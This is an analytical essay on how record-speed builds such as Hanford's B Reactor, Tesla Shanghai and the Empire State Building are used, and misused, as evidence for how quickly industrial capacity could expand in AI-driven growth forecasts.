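# Record-speed industrial construction as evidence of how fast new facilities can be built

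## Construction lead times and why record builds are cited

Record-speed industrial construction is the building of a factory, power plant or data centre in a small fraction of the usual time for its kind. Most large plants take years to build, but a few have taken months. Some writers on economic growth and artificial intelligence (AI) cite these cases to argue that companies and governments could generally add industrial capacity in months, given enough money and urgency.

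Four of the best-known cases come from the Second World War and recent years. The American atomic bomb programme built the B Reactor, which made plutonium, at Hanford, Washington State, in about a year. It also built uranium enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the first of which is usually said to have delivered material about a year after groundbreaking. Tesla's car factory in Shanghai went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026). The AI company xAI says it built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, for training AI models, in 122 days.

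These figures cover periods that start and end at different events, so comparing them requires a common measure.

### The phases of a lead time

The lead time of a facility is the time from the decision to build it until it produces at its intended rate. It has seven phases:

- Decision: the owner commits money to a plant of a certain kind and size, and the clock starts.
- Design: engineers settle the layout, the process and the equipment.
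- Approval: public authorities grant the permits, and utilities agree to supply power and water.
- Procurement: the owner orders materials and equipment and waits for delivery.
- Construction: crews prepare the ground, put up the structures and install the equipment.
- Commissioning: engineers test and adjust the installed equipment until the plant runs.
- Ramp-up: output rises from the first units to the intended rate.

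Phases can overlap, so adding up their lengths overstates the total. The critical path, the longest chain of tasks in which each must wait for the one before, sets the length of the project. Speeding up a task outside this path does not shorten the project. Large power transformers, for example, take two to four years to arrive from most manufacturers, according to Electrical Contractor's *How long does it take to power a data center*. An owner who orders one on the first day and finishes the building in six months will wait at least another eighteen months for power, unless the plant can get it some other way.

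Build time also depends on what is already at the site. A greenfield plant is built on a site without usable buildings or utility connections, while a brownfield plant reuses an existing building, site or connection. The difference is large in the United States. Denain and Rivière estimate that completely refitting an existing car assembly plant takes 6 to 10 months, and cite Ford's Louisville plant, which switched from petrol to electric vehicles in 8 to 10 months. By comparison, a new plant in most Western countries takes two years or more. Denain and Rivière see less to gain from a refit in China, where new plants already go up quickly.

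People usually use record builds to estimate the floor, meaning the shortest lead time achievable for a given kind of facility under stated conditions. The floor for a car plant in China with unlimited money differs from the floor for the same plant in Germany on an ordinary budget, and neither is much use for estimating how fast a chip factory can be built.

Typical lead times are better documented than the shortest possible ones. Brooks (2000), in *The Facts About Time*, collected newspaper and trade-journal reports on plants being built by a sample of companies, and found that the average time from announcement to the end of construction was around two years in most industries. Fernandes and Rigato (2025), in *K Wasn’t Built in a Day*, studied a much larger sample of 42,691 completed projects in India, ranging from steel plants to irrigation canals. The median time from announcement to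 completion was two and a half years, and a tenth of the projects took ten years or more. Manufacturing was among the faster sectors. Brooks found that lead times generally did not depend on project size, but in the Indian data a project that cost 1% more took 0.18% longer. At that rate, a project costing ten times as much would take about 50% longer.

Both studies measure only the time until construction ends, so full lead times, including ramp-up, would be longer. However, neither average is the shortest possible build time. Fernandes and Rigato's main finding is that firms partly choose how fast they build. When a squeeze on bank credit gave Indian firms a reason to want their returns sooner, the more exposed firms sped up projects already under way. If owners ordinarily build more slowly than they could because speed costs money, a record well below the average is unsurprising. It is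 hard to determine how much of the gap comes from a choice that other builders could also make.

Glancy, Kurtzman and Loewenstein (2025), in *Shovel Ready Projects and Commercial Construction Activity's Long and Variable Lags*, followed American commercial building projects month by month from the first concept, before the developer had hired an architect, through final approvals and bidding to completion. Projects that reached construction had spent about a year and a half in planning on average, roughly as long as the construction itself. Developers abandoned nearly half of all the projects they planned, almost always before work began on site. These proportions may not hold for factories. But if planning a factory takes even roughly as long, a count that begins at groundbreaking leaves out a large part of the lead time.

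### Who relies on record builds

Denain and Rivière make the most direct use of a record build. Writing for Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI, they ask how many robots the world could make if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Existing factories would soon be full, and output could not rise much above its current trend until new ones opened. They consider Tesla's Shanghai plant one of the better guides to that delay, because assembling a car is more like assembling a humanoid robot than most other manufacturing is. Assuming enormous demand and no shortage of money, they estimate a delay of 6 to 9 months in China, where new factories usually take 10 to 12 months, and two years or more in most Western countries.

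The estimate of 6 to 9 months matters a great deal because, in the article's main scenario, demand jumps at the end of 2027 and production has only until the end of 2030 to grow. A factory that takes nine months to build has more than two years left to produce and expand, while one that takes two years has a year at most. Shanghai is the only new plant whose building time the article gives, though a separate set of notes has more data, and the low end of the range is shorter than the Shanghai time. That time also runs only from groundbreaking to trial production, so it excludes any work Tesla did before groundbreaking and the later rise to full output. The plant delivered 851,000 cars in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Tesla’s China chief calls Shanghai factory a ‘golden key’*, far more than a trial run would produce. The estimate seems reasonable for construction and commissioning under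 very favourable conditions, but it is probably too short for the full lead time.

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar rely less on fast construction, and use it to support a much bigger claim. Their Forethought research note, *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), considers a world in which AI supplies unlimited mental labour and robots do all physical work, so that factories and robots can make more factories and robots without waiting for human workers. They argue that this stock of machinery could copy itself about once a year with today's physical technology.

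Davidson and Hadshar reach the figure in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing, which adds value each year equal to roughly half the value of its physical capital. If all of that output were new capital, the stock would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten this by a factor of two to four. One objection is that complex factories often take more than a year to build. They call this a small factor because, they say, builders who make a serious effort can finish even a very ambitious factory in under a year, but they give no example.

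The second method, to which Davidson and Hadshar give less weight, estimates how soon a robot would earn back its cost. A robot that costs $100,000 and does six times the work of a labourer on $40,000 a year pays for itself in about five months. But doubling the robot population in five months would also require building new factories in weeks, and factories now take one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar expect that building so fast would be much more expensive, and they doubt that present technology allows it. Accounting for the time and cost of building factories raises their estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human mental labour bring it back to about one year.

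The analysis is presented as a rough note, and its estimates vary. The summary has copying happen "about once per year", while the appendix closes with doubling times "on the order of a few years". In the discussion under the forum version, *The industrial explosion*, Davidson adds that the analysis implicitly assumes the economy reinvests everything it makes. At today's reinvestment rate of about 20%, doubling would take five times as long. That assumption affects the result more than any plausible error about building times. Still, treating building time as a small factor assumes that anyone who tries hard enough can build fast, and a handful of records alone cannot establish that.

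Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, reaches a similar growth rate using government tables of what each industry buys from the others. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder 2026) estimates that a fully automated economy would double its output in well under two years, even with construction delays. Binder assumes that large industrial facilities usually take one to two years from groundbreaking to operation, and about six months under current best practice.

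Other arguments cite wartime conversions in the same way. Benjamin Todd's *Once robots can do physical jobs* roughly calculates that converted car factories might reach an output of a billion robots a year in under five years, and points to the car companies that switched to tanks and aircraft in the Second World War. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary by one of the contributors to a scenario of very rapid AI progress, cites Willow Run, the bomber factory that the American government asked Ford to build. Three years after the request, it was producing a bomber an hour. The scenario supposes that superintelligent AI could manage a comparable transition in one year, though the commentary expresses doubt about this. Willow Run's three years are much closer to a true lead time than Shanghai's eight months, because they run from the request to a high rate of output.

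Not everyone expects factories to be built at record speed. A participant in Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?* thinks that getting from a working humanoid prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots would take 10 to 20 years, partly because factories and regulatory approval take time. This estimate is not strictly comparable with Todd's, which is for yearly output rather than robots in use, but the gap between them is far too large for that difference to explain.

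### Why the building time matters

If AI made engineering nearly instant, design would take almost no time, and some of the work of preparing permit applications and choosing suppliers would also go faster. Concrete would still need time to harden, suppliers would still need time to make the equipment, and officials might take as long as before to decide. If a project spent eighteen months in planning and eighteen in construction, eliminating planning would only halve the total, and better engineering could not eliminate all of it, because planning includes waiting for finance and approvals. As engineering gets faster, construction takes up a larger share of the lead time.

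For a growing industrial economy, a little arithmetic shows the size of the effect. Growth models call the delay between spending on new capital and its first output the construction lag. Take an economy that puts all of its output into new machinery and would double every year if each plant worked from the moment its owner paid for it. With a construction lag of L years, its growth rate r satisfies

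r = g × e^(−rL),

where g is the growth rate without any lag, here 0.69 a year. A lag of six to nine months, Denain and Rivière's range for China, stretches the doubling time from 12 months to about 16 or 17. A lag of two years, their lower figure for the West, stretches it to 24. So slow building would not prevent rapid growth under these (very generous) assumptions, but it would take away a good part of the speed. The effect is starkest at the beginning, when for the whole length of the first lag no new plant has opened at all.

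### Questions to put to a record

Willow Run had nearly unlimited money and government support, talented managers, and a parent company that already knew how to build and staff factories. Astral Codex Ten lists these advantages in order to explain the speed. They are also reasons to ask whether a builder without them could match it. Anyone who meets a record build as evidence about some other project can ask:

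1. When does the count start and stop? Moving from the decision to groundbreaking, or from full output to first output, can remove a year or more without anyone having built faster.
2. What was already there? A building, a power connection or an experienced workforce may have taken years to create before the count began.
3. Which permits did the builder need, and did a government hurry them or waive them?
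4. Did the project take materials, equipment or workers ahead of other users, and who waited as a result?
5. How much more did the owner pay than a slower schedule would have cost?
6. Which steps would have taken just as long with twice the money and twice the workers?
7. Has the same builder, or anyone else, done it again at the same speed?
8. Could many such projects go ahead at the same time, or would they compete for the same crews and suppliers?

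## What a single record proves about the shortest possible time

A record build proves that a certain speed is possible, because somebody has achieved it. If a builder finished a facility in time T under conditions C, the floor under those conditions cannot be longer than T:

floor(C) ≤ T.

A record shows that the shortest possible time under the same conditions is no longer than the record time. The conditions are everything that affected the speed, including the site, the budget, the workforce, the law, how busy the suppliers were, and the weather. One genuine case is enough to establish this limit, however unusual it is. People call a record an existence proof because it shows that something is possible, but not that it is usual or repeatable.

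The upper bound also applies to any other project whose conditions are at least as good in every respect that affects construction time. If conditions are worse in even one of these respects, the bound may not hold, although the record may still be a useful clue. A slow project gives only a weak upper bound, and no project gives a lower bound. For example, a plant that took six years might have taken two under a better organised owner.

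A typical project usually takes far longer than the record, even among similar projects of the same period. In Nintil's *Building skyscrapers, and spending on major projects*, José Luis Ricón discusses the P-80, an American jet fighter of the Second World War. A team of 23 engineers and 105 mechanics built the first prototype in 143 days, working ten hours a day, seven days a week, while the government made sure they had every part they needed. Among other jets of the war, the German Messerschmitt 262 took about two years to get from design to test flight, and the British Gloster Meteor took about four. The shortest possible time for a wartime jet prototype, with all the P-80 team's advantages, was therefore at most 143 days, but an air force's next prototype would probably have taken longer.

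A single record proves that the shortest possible time is no longer than the record time. It doesn't prove that nobody can go faster, or that the time is typical. In their note on the industrial explosion, Davidson and Hadshar come close to treating a record as the limit when they ask how fast robots could ever multiply. Citing fruit fly populations, which can double in days, they take days or weeks as the limit for self-replicating machines. A commenter objected that there is no reason to think evolution found the shortest possible doubling time. If machines can do what fruit flies do, which is a large assumption, their shortest doubling time is days at most and could be less.

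### Carrying a record over to another project

Anyone who uses a record to estimate how fast a new facility can be built assumes that the same chain of tasks determines the length of both projects, that the new builder can get the conditions the record builder had, that the two facilities are similar in scale, and that both build times are measured between the same starting and ending events.

Two New York skyscrapers show that a record construction time may not apply to a project with a different critical path. *Fast*, Patrick Collison's list of ambitious things that people did quickly, gives 410 days for the construction of the Empire State Building, which opened in 1931. According to Brian Potter's *Building Fast and Slow Part II*, less than four months passed between the idea and the start of site clearing. The next building to become the world's tallest was the World Trade Center, about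 three miles away, and 410 days would have been a very poor guide to how long it would take to build.

Ground conditions slowed construction of the World Trade Center. *The twin towers* (Nemo, 2026) explains that bedrock lay under 70 feet of rubble, sand, silt and clay. Because the site was next to the Hudson River, the Port Authority, the public agency in charge, had to enclose it in an underground concrete wall before digging it out, using a method new to American building construction. According to Potter's *Building Fast and Slow Part IV*, excavation began in August 1966, and by the following March crews had poured three of the wall's 158 sections. They finished the wall in March 1968. The first steel went up that August, two years after excavation began, which was nearly twice as long as the entire Empire State Building took to build. Crews also had to move a mass of undocumented pipes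 and cables, and to hold up two railway tubes in mid-air while trains ran through them.

According to Geo-Institute's *Foundations History Twin Towers*, the Port Authority planned the work with the critical path method, in one of its first uses on a large civil engineering project, so poor scheduling is not an obvious cause of the delay. The towers were a much bigger job than the Empire State Building, which explains some of the later delay, but the wall alone would have made a 410-day schedule impossible.

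The conditions behind a record may be impossible to repeat. Marinship, a wartime shipyard in Sausalito, California, is one of the most impressive entries on Collison's list because its time is counted from the start of the project. The United States Maritime Commission telegraphed the builder, W. A. Bechtel, on 2 March 1942. A week later, its officials approved the proposal ten minutes into the presentation. The yard completed its first ship 197 days after the telegram, even though work waited two weeks for 42 families to move off the site. A shipbuilder today could copy the yard's layout, but would be unlikely to get approval in ten minutes or have an inhabited site cleared in two weeks.

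Broad Group, a Chinese air-conditioner maker that moved into prefabricated buildings, tried to extend its construction records to a much taller building. It had put up a 15-storey hotel in a week and a 30-storey hotel in 15 days, according to BD+C's *Asia's modular miracle*. Both went up at about two storeys a day. It then planned Sky City, a 220-storey tower, and said it would finish in 90 days after the foundations, at five storeys a day, as Dezeen's *Broad Group starts work on world's tallest tower* reported. The company was assuming that its pace would more than double on a building seven times as high, where cranes lift everything further and the lower floors carry far more weight. Local officials decided that the project lacked the necessary approvals, according to Mingtiandi's *Changsha's Broad Group Builds 57-Storey Tower in Just 19 Days*, and Broad never built the tower, so the assumption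 was not tested.

The build time of Mini Sky City, the 57-storey tower in that headline, depends heavily on which start and finish dates are used. BD+C reports that before any floors went up, Broad's factory spent four and a half months making 2,736 modules, and the foundations took five months. Broad then added the first 20 floors in 2014 and the other 37 between 31 January and 17 February 2015, according to The Independent. Those 37 floors alone took 18 calendar days. At three floors a day, the rate Broad claimed, 57 floors would take 19 days, so the 19-day figure seems to count only the days when crews were adding floors at full speed. BD+C dates the start of construction to January 2014, about 13 months before the last floor was added, and that period includes a pause after the first 20 floors. That is still quick for a tower of this size, but 13 months is the right figure to compare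 with an ordinary project.

### The fastest of a hundred

A record can meet all four premises and still mislead, because people notice it only after it turns out to be fast. Simple arithmetic shows how large this selection effect can be.

Suppose that 100 owners each build a similar plant, with a median lead time of 24 months. Suppose also that the lead times follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. This is a natural shape for lead times, which cannot fall below zero but sometimes run very long. If the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, about two-thirds of the plants take between 15 and 40 months. The fastest will take roughly

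T = m × e^(−σz),

where m is the median, σ is the standard deviation of the logarithms, and z is how many standard deviations below the middle the lowest draw usually falls. For 100 draws z is about 2.46, so the fastest plant takes 24 × e^(−1.23), or about 7 months. All 100 owners could be equally skilled and equally well funded, and one of them would still look like a genius.

The result depends on the number of plants and on how widely lead times vary:

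| Number of plants | Fastest, if σ = 0.3 | Fastest, if σ = 0.5 | Fastest, if σ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15.3 months | 11.3 months | 8.4 months |
| 100 | 11.5 months | 7.0 months | 4.3 months |
| 1,000 | 9.2 months | 4.9 months | 2.6 months |

A σ of 0.5 does not seem too high. If the completion times in Fernandes and Rigato's Indian data were lognormal, the gap between the median project and the slowest tenth would imply a σ of about 1.1, though much of that spread must come from combining projects as different as canals and steel plants.

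The selection effect doesn't weaken the bound. The seven-month plant exists, so seven months is possible under the conditions it had, including good luck. But the selection effect does weaken explanations for the plant's speed and forecasts based on it. An observer who looks only at the fastest plant will credit its contractor, management or country, when the other 99 plants may have had the same advantages. The same builder's next plant will probably be slower. The best guess for it would be about 13 months if half the variance in the logarithms of construction time came from lasting advantages and half from luck, or the ordinary 24 months if it all came from luck.

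The chance of a three-month plant among the same hundred would be roughly 1 in 600, so a different method, different conditions or a wrong date would be a more sensible explanation than luck. A record also needs less discounting for luck when the builder names the date in advance, since an average owner who promises seven months has less than a 1% chance of managing it by luck. The Empire State Building's owners settled on 1 May 1931 before construction began, and they met the date. Luck is a poor explanation for that, unless many other developers made similar promises and missed them.

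### What lists of fast projects leave out

Missed promises are hard to count because lists of fast projects leave them out. Collison asks readers for more examples, so his list draws on almost any project that someone remembers as quick. It includes the Pentagon (491 days from the start of construction) and Disneyland (366 days). Sky City would surely be near the top if Broad had kept its promise to finish it in 90 days.

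The World Trade Center is missing as well, although its builders tried hard to save time. They bought automatic welding machines that could do in seven minutes what took a worker two days. According to *Building Fast and Slow Part IV*, the machines never worked reliably, so welders did the job by hand, on joints twice as large as hand welding would have needed. The crane supplier fitted untested prototype pumps to reach the required lifting speed, but those failed too, and slower pumps replaced them.

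A list of records leaves out the failures, which makes success look more likely than it is. If ten owners attempt a nine-month schedule and one succeeds, the list shows only that one. An owner deciding whether to attempt the same schedule needs to know that the other nine failed and how late they finished, because a rushed job that goes wrong can take longer than an ordinary one.

Comparing all buildings of a kind, fast and slow, is better than relying on a single record. Ricón did roughly this for buildings taller than 200 metres, comparing how many metres their builders added per year. His source was incomplete, may have ignored stoppages and gave construction times only in whole years, which matters most for the fastest buildings. If it listed the Empire State Building's 410 days as one year, the building's speed would rise from about 340 metres a year to about 380. Ricón also left Broad's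 buildings out of most of his charts, and he left a North Korean apartment complex, whose reported speed he doubted, out of his comparisons of the fastest buildings by city and by year. Excluding outliers is reasonable when estimating the usual pace, but they are the evidence for the shortest possible time. They are also the entries most likely to be wrong, because an error that shortens a building's recorded time moves it up the ranking.

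With those cases set aside, the fastest buildings were the Empire State Building and 40 Wall Street, both built in New York at the start of the Great Depression. American skyscrapers went up more slowly before and after. If chance alone explained the speed, the fastest buildings would be spread over many cities and decades, so something about New York in those years probably helped. Ricón considers the race to build the world's tallest tower and laxer regulation as possible causes, but he found no obvious law that ended the fast period. The Empire State Building doesn't seem to have been exceptionally expensive either. He estimates that it cost roughly $3,300 per square metre in 2018 dollars, compared with $3,100 for the John Hancock Center in Chicago.

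A commenter under the essay suggests that the Depression had left workers and materials idle. This seems plausible. By contrast, the World Trade Center's planners wanted about 5,000 workers at the peak and never had more than 3,600, according to Nemo. If idle labour was the main cause of the record, a builder cannot reproduce it by spending more.

Collison notes that a disproportionate share of the physical infrastructure on his list dates from before 1970, and he points to writers who blame changes in American government. Ricón's data show that the Depression-era skyscrapers were exceptional, but give little reason to think that builders were generally faster in the past.

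### Records and more capable planners

Human managers ran all of these record-setting projects, so someone who expects AI to become far more capable than people may object that the records are little guide to what AI could do. The objection is partly right. A record doesn't establish how much shorter the shortest possible time is, and better planning can only reduce that time or leave it unchanged.

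The shortest possible time may be below the record, but any specific lower figure needs its own physical argument. To defend six weeks for a car plant, for example, someone has to list the tasks on the critical path and explain how long each would take with perfect planning, including those, such as the hardening of concrete, that planning does not speed up.

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) makes a similar case about future technology. It considers the fruit fly comparison weak evidence on its own, and likely to turn into "reference class tennis", in which each side answers the other's example with one it prefers. It asks researchers to pick a specific technology, state their assumptions about AI, and work out how long the AI would need to develop it. One of its examples of this approach is a study by Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that abundant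 robot labour could build, and found that it could double in weeks. No construction record comes near that speed, but critics can check the design part by part, which they cannot do with an appeal to superior intelligence.

Epoch AI offers a lower bound in reply to the complaint that nobody can model a superintelligence. If a billion AIs no better than the best human experts could build something within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. It also points out that physics has sometimes settled whether a technology was possible well before there was an example. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky used an equation for rocket motion to argue that liquid fuels could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket reached space. Epoch AI admits that it picked successful cases, so the example shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

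Sceptics who claim that AI could not beat a record also have to identify the steps that would stop it. Until one side has done this, a forecaster should put some probability on times below the record, if only because further attempts would probably break it. In the example above, going from 100 plants to 1,000 cuts the fastest time from 7.0 months to 4.9 with no improvement in methods. The curve should not be extrapolated much further, because a lognormal distribution has no minimum above zero, and with enough plants the fastest time would become impossibly short.

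## Choosing the start and finish dates: Hanford's B Reactor

A facility's build time depends on which start and finish dates are chosen. Historical accounts mostly agree on when the main events happened at Hanford's B Reactor, the world's first full-scale nuclear reactor. But official descriptions have given its construction time as 11 months and as 13 months, and other reasonable choices of dates give up to 26 months.

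The Manhattan Project, the American programme to make an atomic bomb, needed plutonium, which hardly exists in nature. Workers at Hanford sealed uranium in aluminium cans to make fuel slugs and loaded them into a reactor, where neutrons turned a little of the uranium into plutonium. Chemical separation plants nearly ten miles away then dissolved the slugs and extracted the plutonium. The chemical company DuPont designed, built and ran these facilities for the government, with ample money and high priority for scarce materials.

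### When the work began

The construction history by the Manhattan District (1946), the Army unit in charge of the programme, dates the start of construction to 18 March 1943, when surveyors began laying out the reactor areas. Three other sources give 7 June but don't identify the work that began that day: the National Park Service's *B Reactor*, the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor*, and Griffin and Sharpe's *Hanford B Reactor Building Hazard Assessment Report* (1999).

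Sivula's newspaper history, *How a small reactor in Eastern WA became the world’s first nuclear* (2024), counts from 27 August and describes the work as excavation for the reactor. *100 Area*, a more detailed chronology from the government's Office of Scientific and Technical Information (OSTI), shows that crews were then starting on the cooling-water plant and did not mark out the reactor building until 10 October. The Department of Energy's *The B Reactor National Historic Landmark* and a second National Park Service page, *Hanford*, both count from October.

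Work on the water plant could start first, without the reactor's detailed drawings, because the plant's size depended on the reactor's heat output, which DuPont's engineers had already set at 250,000 kilowatts. The reactor could not run without the water, so counting from October leaves out six weeks of necessary construction.

All four dates come after the decision to build. The Manhattan District traces its authority to a report that President Roosevelt approved in June 1942, but nobody had produced a nuclear chain reaction by then, and the Army was still planning to put the plant in Tennessee. Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago produced the first one on 2 December 1942. On 14 December, scientists, Army officers and DuPont agreed to look for a remote site in the West, according to *Manhattan Project Buildings and Facilities at the Hanford Site* (Gerber, 1993). DuPont signed its agreement the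 same month, according to SNAC, an archival database. December 1942 seems the best date for the decision, because by then the government had a builder, proof that a chain reaction was possible and a plan to find a site.

### When the work ended

DuPont's construction division handed the reactor to the operators on 13 September 1944, and Fermi loaded the first fuel slug that day. The reactor went critical, meaning it sustained a chain reaction, late on 26 September. OSTI dates the first removal of irradiated slugs to 25 December, but Gerber dates the first removal of fully irradiated fuel to 24 November.

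In February 1945, the reactor reached its full design power, and Colonel Franklin Matthias, the Army engineer in charge of Hanford, carried the first sample of its plutonium by train to Los Angeles. There he handed it to a courier from Los Alamos, the bomb laboratory in New Mexico.

The table gives the number of months between each start and each finish. Where only the month of a date is certain, the calculation uses the middle of that month, so the date could be off by about half a month.

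| Start | First fuel loading, 13 Sept 1944 | Criticality, 26 Sept 1944 | First irradiated fuel out, 25 Dec 1944 | Full power and first plutonium delivery, Feb 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont's agreement, Dec 1942 | 20.9 | 21.4 | 24.3 | 26.0 |
| Site works, 18 March 1943 | 17.9 | 18.3 | 21.2 | 22.9 |
| Unspecified work, 7 June 1943 | 15.2 | 15.6 | 18.6 | 20.3 |
| Water plant, 27 Aug 1943 | 12.6 | 13.0 | 15.9 | 17.6 |
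| Reactor building, 10 Oct 1943 | 11.1 | 11.5 | 14.5 | 16.2 |

The Department of Energy's "just 11 months" is the smallest figure in the table. It covers the period from the start of work on the reactor building to the first fuel loading, two weeks before the reactor started operating. An older official page, also called *B Reactor*, gives thirteen months, which fits the period from the start of work on the water plant to criticality. Both figures are correct for the events they cover. The lead time, from DuPont's agreement to take part until the reactor reached full power, was about 26 months.

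The choice of start date affects B Reactor's measured construction time more than the choice of finish date does. Counting from the start of work on the reactor building instead of from DuPont's agreement shortens it by almost ten months, while stopping at the first fuel loading instead of at full power shortens it by five.

The 11.5 months between October and criticality are more informative than the 26-month count for someone who already has a finished design, a cleared site and housing for the workforce, and wants to know how long the reactor itself might take. Such a builder would be unusual, though, and most people who quote the shorter figure are not asking about that situation.

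### How DuPont compressed the work

Even 26 months is short for the first plant of its kind. DuPont saved much of the time by building while its engineers were still designing, a practice now called fast-tracking. It released the reactor's basic design drawings on 4 October 1943, and its engineers drove the first stakes for the building six days later. Bill McCue, a chemical engineer who helped to run the reactor, told Sivula that crews poured the first concrete without blueprints. The Army's companion volume on the design work (Manhattan District, 1946) dates the completion of the final drawings to March 1945, when the reactor was already at full power.

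DuPont also bought steel plate and pipe before the design was complete and stored them, so that workshops could start cutting as soon as they knew the shapes. When no single supplier could make a whole part, DuPont sent the half-finished piece from one supplier to another. Early in 1944 it moved some of its designers to Hanford, where they could approve minor changes without consulting the head office in Wilmington, Delaware.

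DuPont also built B Reactor without a full pilot plant. The X-10 reactor at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, served as a partial one, but its initial design output was 1,000 kilowatts, 1/250 of B Reactor's, and it was cooled by air instead of water. It started up on 4 November 1943, nearly a month after work on the B Reactor building began. According to the Nuclear Museum, there was no time to build another pilot plant or to test the many new engineering solutions rigorously.

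The construction of the reactor building was fairly ordinary. Crews tested the ground by loading it at seven points. It failed at three, where they dug deeper and filled the holes with concrete. The walls were well above ground by the end of 1943. In February 1944, before the building was finished, workers put a temporary cover over the spot where the reactor would stand and began to assemble the reactor.

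Assembly took about six months. The cast-iron base and most of the shielding were in place by mid-May. Stacking the graphite, which slows the neutrons, and adding the top shield took another month, and the pipes, wires and instruments took two more. The finished core was 1,200 tons of graphite with 2,004 aluminium tubes running through it, and workers had to lay its blocks to within five thousandths of an inch. Space around the core was limited, so DuPont added shifts instead of enlarging the crews.

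OSTI says the reactor was complete by mid-August. DuPont's operating department had asked for it by 16 August, but the Manhattan District reports that the building was three weeks late because some materials-handling equipment arrived late. The lift cab for the face where the fuel came out was so far behind that its freight car was fitted with different couplings and hoses and sent to Hanford in a passenger train.

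Hanford needed a very large workforce in a nearly empty part of Washington State. ASCE puts the peak at about 45,000 workers in mid-1944 and the average at 22,000. Because so many workers left, recruiters interviewed 262,040 people and hired 94,307, about two for every job at the peak. The Park Service gives a higher figure for hires, about 120,000. In September 1943 DuPont lengthened the normal working week from 48 hours to 54, and many people worked ten or more hours a day, seven days a week, for months.

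These workers needed housing first, so DuPont gave the construction camp precedence over other work at Hanford. When building the camp began to take too many carpenters and labourers away from the plant, the company switched to prefabricated huts. By summer 1944 the camp held about 50,000 people, according to Atomic Archive's *Hanford Takes Shape*. Measuring construction time from the start of the reactor building leaves out the first months of work on the camp, even though the reactor building depended on it.

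The government obtained the land by condemnation, a legal procedure for taking private property for public use in return for payment. It filed its petition on 23 February 1943, and Matthias had orders to acquire half a million acres. Many farmers rejected the Army's first offers and went to court for more money. Matthias settled out of court because time mattered more to the project than money. DuPont turned about 50 of the vacated houses into field offices and stores. It also got permission to start repairing the local railway about three months before the government owned it.

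Electricity was already available. The Grand Coulee and Bonneville dams on the Columbia River were among the reasons for choosing Hanford, according to the Nuclear Museum, and they supplied the finished plant. DuPont tapped existing transmission lines for construction power. None of the counts in the table would have been possible if the reactor had needed a new power station, and they all exclude the years that other builders spent on the dams.

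### Xenon poisoning and the spare fuel channels

A few hours after the reactor started up on 26 September, it began to lose power. The operators pulled the control rods further out to keep the reaction going, but the reactor shut down the following day. Early on 28 September it restarted by itself.

The cause was a gas, xenon-135, that the reactor was making inside its own fuel. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and on average at least one of these must split another uranium atom to keep the chain reaction going. The rest escape or are absorbed by the water, the metal and the fragments of split atoms. One common fragment is iodine-135, which decays into xenon-135 over several hours. Xenon-135 absorbs neutrons extremely readily, so as it built up, fewer were left to sustain the reaction. Pulling out the control rods, which also absorb neutrons, made up for the loss for a while,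 but the reaction died out once the rods were fully withdrawn.

With the reactor off, no new iodine formed, and the xenon gradually decayed into something less absorbent. Eventually enough neutrons were free for the reaction to start again, and the reactor would have kept repeating the cycle. John Wheeler, a physicist working with DuPont, worked out the cause from the timing. He recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that the delays suggested one radioactive substance was turning into another, and that iodine and xenon fitted perfectly on a chart of atomic nuclei.

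Wheeler had worried beforehand about something of this kind. A barn is a unit of how readily an atom captures neutrons. According to his DuPont colleague Dale Babcock, in the Nuclear Museum's *Dale Babcock’s Interview (1986)*, Wheeler had calculated that a fragment would threaten the reactor only if it exceeded about 150,000 barns. The highest known value for any atom was about 50,000. Xenon-135 turned out to have about 3.5 million. The effect had been too small to notice at the pilot plant's low power.

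Adding more uranium solved the problem because it released enough extra neutrons to outweigh those lost to the xenon. The reactor had room for the extra uranium only because DuPont had built more fuel channels than the physicists' design required. The original design had 1,500 channels according to Babcock, or 1,600 according to Sivula, and DuPont raised the number to 2,004. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, some of the scientists complained that the company was being too cautious.

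Accounts differ on who deserves the credit. The Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room* names George Graves, a DuPont engineer, while Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up* credits his colleague Hood Worthington, who had insisted on a margin of a third. The margin was only just enough, since the reactor ran steadily with about 1,950 channels in use, according to Physics Today. With 1,500 it could not have produced plutonium at the planned rate, and its thick shielding would have made adding channels later very difficult.

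Operators filled the extra channels gradually over the next three months, and the reactor reached full power in February 1945. It is hard to tell how much of that time was due to the xenon, because operators would probably have raised the power of a new kind of reactor cautiously anyway. Sivula reports that the problem put the project behind schedule.

Measuring construction time only to an early milestone can favor the wrong decision. When DuPont added the spare channels, the shielding blocks that the fuel had to pass through were almost ready to ship, and Babcock remembered the resulting delay as acceptable. The channels only added to the time needed to reach fuel loading, but they probably shortened the time to full power more than any other measure in the project.

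### Work that DuPont postponed

DuPont also built the reactor quickly by leaving other parts of Hanford until later. In summer 1943 it was short of labour and had no formal blueprints for the chemical separation plants, so it stopped work on them and concentrated its workers on B Reactor. At the end of 1943, the separation plants were still only two huge holes in the ground, according to Atomic Archive, and the western separation area was only 3% complete, according to the Manhattan District.

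The halt was good scheduling and may not have delayed the plutonium at all. The separation plants had nothing to process until the reactor had irradiated some fuel, and the western area was finished in December 1944, when, according to OSTI, the first slugs came out of the reactor. But the reactor could not supply plutonium without the separation plants, so its construction time is a poor guide for anyone who needs the whole complex. The reactor also went up quickly in late 1943 partly because it had workers who would otherwise have been building the rest.

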